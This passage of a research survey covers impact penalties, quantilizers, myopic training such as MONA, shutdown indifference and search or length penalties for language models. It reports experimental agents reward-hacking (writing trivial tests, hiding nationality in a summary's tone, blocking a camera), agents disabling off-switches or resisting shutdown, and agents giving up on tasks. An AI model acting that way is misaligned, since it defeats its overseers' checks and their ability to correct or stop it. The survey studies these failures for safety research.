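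The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and their way of counting changes, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for one measure over the other.

The agent without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with waiting for only one step. If the auxiliary task gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1 point instead of the 250 at stake. The full method looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model and found the larger difference.

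This penalty, too, could make the agent do nothing as a side effect. Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total auxiliary reward available to an idle agent, then multiplied the result by a weight λ. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary reward to zero. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal was therefore λ, so the agent received 1 − λ points. It still gained 0.33 points when λ was 0.67, but it never went to the goal when λ was above 1.

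### Larger environments

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world with a thousand states. SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states. Its cells live, die and spread by simple rules, so a small disturbance can grow. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the suite, concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

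Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got attainable utility preservation to work there with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a network to compress random views of the game into one number and used that number as the reward. The agent's task was to build or remove certain patterns, and damage meant disturbing green cells that its task reward ignored. These are the results relative to the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

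| Task | Reward | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The penalty reduced damage in all four tasks, though by widely varying amounts. It sometimes increased reward too, and Turner and colleagues suspected it was acting as reward shaping. They tested the agents on their training levels, and damage tended to rise when there were more of these levels. They also couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, even though adding more had helped in the gridworlds. The method also doesn't prevent damage during training.

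SafeLife was also a harder test of the starting state baseline. In two of the tasks where little changed by itself, an agent that lost points for every cell that differed from the start did less damage than one using attainable utility preservation, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the starting state baseline wandered and usually earned no reward.

Later papers still use several of these designs. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables and penalises any change in the others from their starting state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, the choice that failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model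 agents by comparing overseers' scores for an action and a cautious alternative. They raise the penalty's weight after harmful outcomes, so somebody still has to define which outcomes count as harmful.

In SafeLife, raising the penalty's weight made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports an "inaction trap" with penalties on an agent's individual steps. When the penalty was the only training signal, task success fell to zero in every run.

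### Low-impact agents

Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer could start with a large weight on the penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) had already considered this approach and judged it unsafe for a very powerful system. The designer might lower the weight a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction might make it behave dangerously. The cleaning robot's plan changed just as suddenly when the penalty on the stairs crossed a threshold. There might also be no safe setting. News that the system had done anything could influence economic policy or later AI research, so any visible action might count as a large impact.

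Their system maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its ordinary goal, R measures its impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no gain is large enough to pay for an enormous impact. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the system on. To make that world possible, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measuring impact with millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A system that took over the world would probably disturb some of them. One version of R is the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of values for these facts. Using probabilities keeps small accidents from counting as large impacts. If the system serves breakfast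 to a voter who then decides a close election, it couldn't have predicted the result, so the probabilities barely change.

As written, this version of R can also miss large changes. Suppose there are only 100 facts, each with two equally likely values, so every combination has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the system fixes half of them, the most likely combinations still have a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵, and R stays close to zero. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one of several options. Another measures how much information a later observer would need to tell whether the system had ever been on.

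"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also proposes ways to get useful work out of a system that is penalized for having any large effect. In one example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI system, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each system's objective covers only what happens if the other is off. If Bob were off, the laser would miss, so Alice's answer would have little impact in the only case her objective covers. The same is true for Bob. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the systems can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it could see was false.

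### Planners that protect other agents' goals

Attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own abilities, which may differ from everyone else's. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a planner should consider the agents who will act after it.

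In symbolic planning, a state is a list of true facts, and each action adds or removes some of them. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes its goal true. It can also be set to minimise the number of facts it changes, the number of other agents' goals it makes unachievable, or the number of their existing plans it stops from working. Only the agent's own actions change the state in this setting, so comparing the result with the starting state doesn't lead to interference.

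Klassen and colleagues didn't need a new planning algorithm, because they rewrote each task as an ordinary problem of finding the cheapest plan. To minimise changed facts, the rewritten problem works like this:

1. The agent reaches its original goal and takes a special action called "end", after which it can't take ordinary actions.
2. It must then tick off every fact that the goal doesn't mention. This is free if the fact is unchanged and costs 1 if it has changed.
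3. The cheapest complete plan is therefore one that reaches the goal with the fewest changes.

To protect other agents' goals, the planner saves a copy of the final state and plans for each of the other agents in turn, restoring the copy after each attempt. Each goal it gives up on adds to the cost. To protect existing plans, it works backwards through each one to find the conditions under which the remaining steps would still succeed.

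In the paper's main example, a truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and a beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares. The truck can clean up to three of them. An ordinary plan blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising changed facts reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, because the measure counts every oily square equally. Minimising blocked goals left only one blocked.

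| Problem | Blocked goals, ordinary plan | Blocked goals, fewest changes | Blocked goals, goals protected | Ordinary planning time | Total time, goals protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 39 s |
| Floor tiles, third problem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s | 100 s |
| Storage, third problem | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 17 s |
| The same, with three times the objects | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 102 s |

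In the other seven of the twelve test problems, excluding one more copy of the storage problem, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so there was nothing to improve. All three methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Part of the gap in the table may come from the software, since protecting goals mostly required a different planning program. Objects irrelevant to the task also slowed the planner down. Minimising changed facts took about 8 seconds on the storage problem and 213 seconds when adding such objects tripled the total.

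Klassen and colleagues don't report the length of the plans. Their rewritten problems give the agent's own actions a cost of zero, so a planner isn't penalized for taking a long detour to prevent just one blocked goal.

These planners can protect only what their models describe. If a model has no fact for "the vase is broken", the planner can't count a broken vase. In the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, which has no experiments, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that this problem may grow when systems learn their models from data. A person who writes a model by hand usually writes the goal to fit it. With a learned model, the person setting the goal may not know which facts the model contains or exactly what they mean, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". People without training may also expect the planner to fill in common-sense limits.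 But a learned model with a large vocabulary could include the vase even if the person forgot it, so the planner could avoid breaking it.

### Arguments over impact penalties

Supporters of impact penalties assume that designers will get objectives wrong. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that an agent that can still pursue random goals can also pursue the right one, once its designers have worked out what that is. The SafeLife results give this some support, because an auxiliary reward that nobody had designed for the task reduced the damage. Turner also proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. A penalty on gaining abilities works against that tendency, but he says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

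Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the first results promising for some kinds of damage but argue that important problems remain. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that many low-impact systems could have a large impact together, and that a system that calculates its own penalty might change how it calculates it. They can patch the first problem by making each system indifferent to the others, but they warn that people stop patching when they can't think of another fault, which doesn't mean the design is safe.

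The history of the baselines fits this warning. The inaction baseline fixed interference but introduced offsetting. The stepwise baseline fixed offsetting but missed delayed effects until researchers added predictions. Krakovna and colleagues accept that their design may create bad incentives they haven't considered. A supporter could reply that these patches are more useful than a ban on one drug or one kind of vase, because a better baseline applies to every task the agent performs. The driving example is a problem for that reply, because the designer has to choose a safe default for that particular task.

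## Limiting how far ahead or how hard a system optimises

An impact penalty limits what an agent's plan may change. A designer can also limit the optimisation itself, by reducing how far ahead the agent looks, how high it aims, how strictly it selects among its options or how much computing it uses. Designers hope that a less optimised plan will be less extreme and therefore less dangerous.

### Shorter foresight

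With a discount factor of γ, a reward r that arrives after k steps is worth γᵏ × r now. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 100 points in 50 steps. It can also accept 1 point now in exchange for losing 100 points in 50 steps.

| γ | Present value of 100 points in 50 steps | 1 now or 100 later? | Value of the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5 | Waits for 100 | −59.5 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | Waits for 100 | −6.7 |
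| 0.9 | 0.5 | Takes 1 now | +0.5 |

A designer might lower the discount factor γ to stop an agent from scheming over the long term, but the same change makes it give up long projects and ignore damage that arrives late. The agent's choice about the bargain switches at a γ of about 0.912, so at 0.9 it accepts.

A shorter horizon can also make an agent more capable. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model of their world from limited data and plan as if the model were correct. Errors in the model add up over time. If it overestimates the reward of some plan by 0.1 points at every step, the error in the plan's total value is 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points when the discount factor γ is 0.99 and 1 point when it is 0.9.

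Let γ₀ be the discount factor that the designer really cares about, and γ the lower one that the agent uses for planning. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning this way is at most

(γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be best at the planning discount, given the rewards. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which is zero when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects data.

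A long horizon makes it easier for bad data to mislead the agent because it enlarges Π, the set of policies that could be best in some world. When the discount factor γ is 0, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward everywhere, whatever the actions lead to, so Π contains only one policy (unless rewards tie). As γ approaches 1, Π grows to include almost every policy, and the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of chance patterns in its data.

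The bound shows the direction of the effect better than its size. With 10 states, 2 actions, 50 samples of each action and a δ of 0.05, the bound can reach 164R at a γ of 0.9, although no policy can lose more than 100R when γ₀ is 0.99. In more informative experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the true 0.99, and rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a tree search with an accurate simulator, where the best depth was intermediate and increased with the number of sampled lines.

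Cutting the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.6 may strengthen an agent that has little data but hold it back later, when it has more. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon saves computation but cannot improve the plan. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines which features of a task keep the loss from a shorter horizon small in that case.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

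A designer can also remove the agent's own foresight and let a person supply it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise

immediate reward + approval

instead of the discounted sum of all later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer gives without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still take a step that pays off much later, but only if the overseer can see why the step is useful.

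This targets plans in which an early step makes a later one easy to fake. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate, thorough set of tests.
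- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality matched the right answer every time and cash flow matched it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.
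- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a gridworld earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, which pays (leaving out discounting) as long as the extra work takes fewer than 100 steps. The MONA agent pushed in one.

Nobody had to identify these tricks in advance, which is an advantage over adding a penalty for each one. But the method doesn't remove tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. An agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

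The approval must not depend on real outcomes either. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. In the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed when the approval was less accurate, but too long a horizon brought back the trick. The designer has to find a horizon that avoids both problems, which may be difficult when the approval is poor.

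Farquhar and colleagues built the tasks to produce this type of cheating, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps. In January 2025, they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. They thought people could probably still detect and correct such cheating before it caused a catastrophe.

### Capped goals and satisficers

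Another approach is to give the agent a goal it can finish. Suppose the objective is worth 1 if a factory makes at least ten paper clips and 0 otherwise. Making a million clips scores no higher than making ten. But the agent's expected score is the probability that it has made at least ten, and it can always try to raise this from 0.99 to 0.999.

That increase is worth 0.009 points. If the objective contains nothing else, the agent will spend any amount to get it, for instance by using the whole factory budget on spare clips and machines to recount them. If the objective also subtracts a millionth of a point for each pound spent, the agent will spend up to £9,000 on this increase. A cap therefore limits how many clips the agent aims to make, but not how much effort it puts into being certain that it has made enough. Go programs that ignore the margin of victory behave similarly, giving up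 part of their lead to make a win slightly more likely.

A satisficer is an agent that stops looking once a plan's expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 9 clips, it accepts a 90 per cent chance of ten clips and doesn't check them again. This avoids the endless counting, but Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out another problem. If E is the expected value,

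E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may then be an easy way to reach the threshold.

A reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 clips. In a game show, she gets 8 clips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9 clips, which she can refuse to get 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

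Others replied that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a complete strategy in advance and keep to it. Armstrong agreed, but thought this showed that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Another objection was that a satisficer whose current plan is good enough has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also be good enough, so the definition of a satisficer doesn't rule it out.

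This second exchange shows that the argument is weaker than its title. The inequality makes becoming a maximiser one of a satisficer's acceptable plans, but doesn't make the satisficer prefer it. The choice among acceptable plans depends on a tie-breaking rule, which the definition doesn't specify. Without a specified rule, a satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do its work, and that maximiser might carry on after the satisficer has stopped.

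Several readers proposed capping the utility function itself. The order of averaging and capping matters. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips has an expected value of 10 clips, so a satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts it. An agent that caps each outcome at 9 clips before averaging values the same gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ clips and rejects it. But this agent is still a maximiser, so it will keep trying to make reaching 9 clips more certain.

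### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer fills the gap in the satisficer's definition with a random choice. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings and ignores the possibility of causing a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the trades that human investors make. It ranks these trades by the objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people would choose it.

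Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be its true cost, which is never negative and which the designer may not know. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it chooses each of them with probability D(a)/q and the others with probability 0. (If one action straddles the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) Its expected cost is therefore

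sum over kept actions of D(a)/q × c(a) ≤ 1/q × sum over all actions of D(a) × c(a)

The right-hand side is the average harm from choosing the way people do, divided by q. With a q of 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times that much harm on average, however badly the designer wrote the objective. The same argument limits the chance that the quantilizer builds a maximiser to do its task, as a satisficer might. If one person in a billion would respond to the task by building a maximiser, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

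The bound becomes useless when 1/q is large compared with how rare the disaster is. Suppose one human trade in a million causes a crash, and the flawed objective ranks that trade highest:

| q | Chance of a crash in one decision | In 1,000 separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% |

A designer who wants results that only one person in a thousand achieves needs a q of about 0.001, which may be unsafe over many decisions. A larger, safer q gives performance little better than a fairly good human's. If people's ordinary actions already carry an intolerable risk, no value of q helps.

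The bound is also much weaker if the system chooses each step of a plan separately. Suppose six trades in a row would cause a crash, and people make each one with a probability of 10 per cent. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses complete plans with a q of 0.1 raises this to at most one in 100,000. If it applies the same q to each trade, it can make all six certain.

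A designer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. The chance of choosing any particular action is then at most N times its base probability. The designer still needs a source of ordinary human behaviour that they trust. A researcher at the research organisation Forethought, discussing its proposal for risk-averse AI systems, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

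### A price on computing

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, an essay from 2015, proposes penalising the effort of finding a plan. In its example, a system that has to collect 10,080 paper clips must minimise the time it takes to find a plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success. The system gains nothing by raising that chance to 99.99 per cent, which removes the weakness of the capped goal. Elaborate plans also take longer to work out, so the system should choose a simple one.

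The penalty applies only once the system has found a good enough plan. Otherwise the system could do best by giving up at once, like the agent that jumped into a pit to avoid a penalty for every step. The essay suggests using a second AI system, which only makes predictions, to judge whether a plan is good enough.

A quick plan may be unsafe, because checking whether it would hurt somebody takes time and the objective favours skipping the check. The penalty also covers only the system's own computing. The essay raises the concern that the system might output a copy of its own program without the time limit and leave the copy to solve the problem. A further penalty on the length of the plan, or denying the system access to its own code, would make this harder. The satisficer has the same loophole, because in both cases the limit applies to one agent and the work can move to another.

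Developers of language models now use effort penalties simply to save computing. A model that reasons in text before answering uses more computing the more it writes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the designer subtracts 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens. Trying earns an average of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 points, while a wrong answer after 100 tokens earns −0.005, so the model learns to give up. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, trying earns an average of 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 points and giving up earns 0.

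*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a method of this type by Arora and Zanette, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With an α of 0.2, a correct answer one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.95, and one that is one standard deviation longer earns 0.85. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly uses a length bonus that is larger for shorter correct answers and zero for wrong ones.

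Even so, *DARTS* (2026) reports that a larger length penalty lowered performance by 2 to 7 per cent across several tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes LEASH, a method that automatically raises the penalty when answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter.

A designer can also reduce a model's reasoning effort without retraining the model. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small separate component to decide when to stop, and multiplies the value of a good action by γ for each checkpoint that passes before it. Suppose stopping now gives a good action 40 per cent of the time, and waiting for ten checkpoints raises that to 90 per cent. Stopping now is worth 0.40. With γ at 0.99, waiting is worth 0.81, so the component waits. With γ at 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.31, so it stops. Because the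 reasoning model is unchanged, the designer can lift the restriction by changing one number.

### Indifference to shutdown

A designer who can't rely on any of these limits will at least want to be able to switch the system off. An agent that expects to make 100 more paperclips if left running has a reason to prevent this. *The Shutdown Problem* argues that denying capable agents every means of resisting would be difficult and costly, and therefore looks for preferences that would keep them from trying.

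Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed an approach called utility indifference. The agent has a normal objective, N, and a second objective, S, that rewards it for shutting down after somebody presses a button. The designer combines them as

- N, if nobody presses the button
- S + θ, if somebody does

The compensation θ is the expected value of N without a press minus the expected value of S with one, both calculated for the action the agent has just taken. With this compensation, a press doesn't change the agent's expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause one.

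The agent now values every action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 clips. Repairing a loose wire in the button takes a little time and lowers this to 99.9, while using the wire to make clips raises it to 101, so the agent takes the wire. It has no reason to keep the button working, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. It also ignores the chance of shutdown when it plans, so it may start a job that is dangerous to leave half finished even if it will almost certainly be off in five minutes.

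Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent to repair its safety measures, avoid deceiving its programmers and pass its obedience on to any new system it builds. Indifference gives the agent no incentive to do these things. The researchers concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different route. He would train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The agent prefers three clips to two if it runs equally long in both cases, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. His example compares two options for an agent that makes paper clips:

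| | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 3 clips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 2 clips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column. Whichever step shutdown comes at, the agent ends up with one fewer clip if it resists. Resisting only improves its chance of a longer run, which it doesn't value, so it allows shutdown.

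The argument assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds among outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley compares this to somebody who likes every ice cream flavour on a wheel equally and so has no reason to bribe the seller to influence the spin. In other situations, it is a mistake to compare options separately under each outcome. Paying a criminal to leave your car alone looks wasteful whether or not the windscreen survives, but it can still be sensible because it makes survival more likely. Thornley replies that the car's owner prefers an intact windscreen, whereas his agent doesn't prefer to run for longer.

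His proof also requires resisting shutdown to have some disadvantage for the agent. If it had none, the numbers in each column would be equal, and the argument would no longer give a reason to expect the agent to allow shutdown. The missing preference can affect other behaviour too. If destruction counts as shutdown, a delivery robot of this type has no reason to slow down for a lorry, because slowing down takes time and only makes a longer run more likely. Thornley argues that his agents can still be useful, but a designer would have to deal with such accidents separately.

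*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. If each repeat cut the reward by a tenth, for example, an agent that had chosen the long run twice would get 0.81 for choosing it again and 1 for choosing the short one, so it would learn to vary its choice. In gridworlds, the agents collected nearly as much reward as possible for each length and chose almost evenly between lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that agents trained to choose this way would plausibly not spend resources resisting shutdown.

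An agent that chooses evenly between run lengths could still resist shutdown half the time, which would make it useless. Thornley answers that a capable agent is never certain how long it will run. Both of its options then include every possible length, as in the table, and it can compare them column by column. The gridworld scores don't test this step, which depends on how more capable agents handle uncertainty.

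John Wentworth and David Lorell also argued that, over a series of choices, an agent with missing preferences would follow plans that are worse than an available alternative in every respect. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this with several theorems. In its comments, one critic worried that the agent might settle on a plan that keeps the button from being pressed and then stop its operators from interfering. Thornley's later argument rules this out only if the agent would have to give something up to stop them.

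## Training language models to do less

A designer can directly edit the formula that defines a planning agent's objective, but a language model contains no such formula. It is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely it is to write each possible next token. Developers who want it to do less of something usually have to train it further. In fine-tuning, they choose examples, such as refusals, and adjust the parameters until the model is more likely to write them. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's own answers more than others. Both methods change the training objective, which affects the model only through its parameters.

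The effects spread because different behaviours use the same parameters. In a toy model, the score for answering a question about poisons is a + b, and the score for a question about medicines is a + c, where the shared parameter a stands for general chemistry. All three parameters start at 1, so both scores are 2. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the score, so lowering the poison score to 1 reduces a and b by 0.5 each. The medicine score then falls to 1.5, although no training example mentioned medicines.

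During training, developers also score only what the model writes. If they reward correct answers and penalise looking things up, a model that knows the answer gets the same reward as one that makes a lucky guess, so the training encourages both answering from knowledge and guessing.

### A price on each search

A language model that can use a search engine is the closest parallel to the planners that lose points at every step. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to answer factual questions from Wikipedia. When only the answer earned a reward, the agents were searching on almost every question by step 50 of training. Later, about half of their searches came after they had found enough evidence.

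The obvious remedy is to penalize each search by a fixed amount. In a preliminary experiment by Tang and colleagues, this reduced searches, but accuracy was lower than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the agent had stopped making searches it needed. They show the result in a chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

A fixed penalty also ignores how the agent changes. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300. Tang and colleagues therefore made the penalty depend on what the agent could currently do:

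1. The agent attempts each question eight times, four times with search and four times without.
2. If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search on that question costs 0.05 points.
3. If no attempt without search is correct but at least one with search is, the agent pays only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer.
4. In all other cases, searching is free.

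The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and it starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. Averaged over seven sets of questions, these were the results for three versions of Qwen, a family of language models:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Searches per question | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
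| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |

Tang and colleagues describe this as maintaining accuracy, though all three averages fell slightly. The loss was larger on some questions that require facts from several pages. On one set of such questions, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 57.6 to 53.6 per cent.

The timing of the penalty affected accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the start, the smallest model made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy fell from 45.8 to 40.9 per cent. When they decided before training which questions needed a search and never updated the list, accuracy was 42.8 per cent.

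An agent that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from searching. Suppose it answers 20 per cent of questions correctly from memory and 25 per cent after a search. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per search, searching earns an average of 0.15 points and answering from memory earns 0.20, so training discourages searching. With practice, the agent might reach 70 per cent and earn 0.60 by searching, but it never gets that practice. This could explain why delaying the penalty helps, but it doesn't explain a collapse as late as step 250.

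### How a small penalty becomes a large one

The training algorithm might explain the late collapse. SAAS uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is also common in training models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm converts each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four answers are correct, three after one search and the fourth after two, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05. The rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which give advantages of about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. With no search penalty and a wrong fourth answer, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of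 the rewards, so one extra search counts as much here as a wrong answer.

As the model improves, more groups should consist entirely of correct answers, and the penalty should matter more, though for the search agents this is only a guess. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about penalties on long reasoning, but for groups in which every answer is wrong. Those answers, too, differ only in length, so even a tiny penalty can determine what the model learns.

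They trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and the researchers varied the weight of a length term for wrong answers. The model started with an accuracy of 88.8 per cent and an average of 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy and average tokens during training:

| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
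|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

At step 400, all five runs looked successful, with answers 16 to 50 per cent shorter and accuracy down by at most 2 points. Four of the runs later collapsed, which a developer who stopped testing at step 400 would have missed. The final results also fit the idea that the size of the penalty hardly matters, since a weight of 0.01 did no better than 0.10.

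The five runs are weaker evidence that the term for wrong answers caused the collapse. If the term made no difference and one of the five runs happened to survive, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that the survivor was one of the two runs without it. Lee and colleagues' wider comparison of 11 reward designs gives their explanation some support. But the formula printed in their paper gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires, so the measured results are more reliable than the proposed mechanism.

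Their remedy gives the bonus only to correct answers, compares each answer's length with a running average, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. On the same test, a model trained this way used 62 per cent fewer tokens than the original model, with about the same accuracy.

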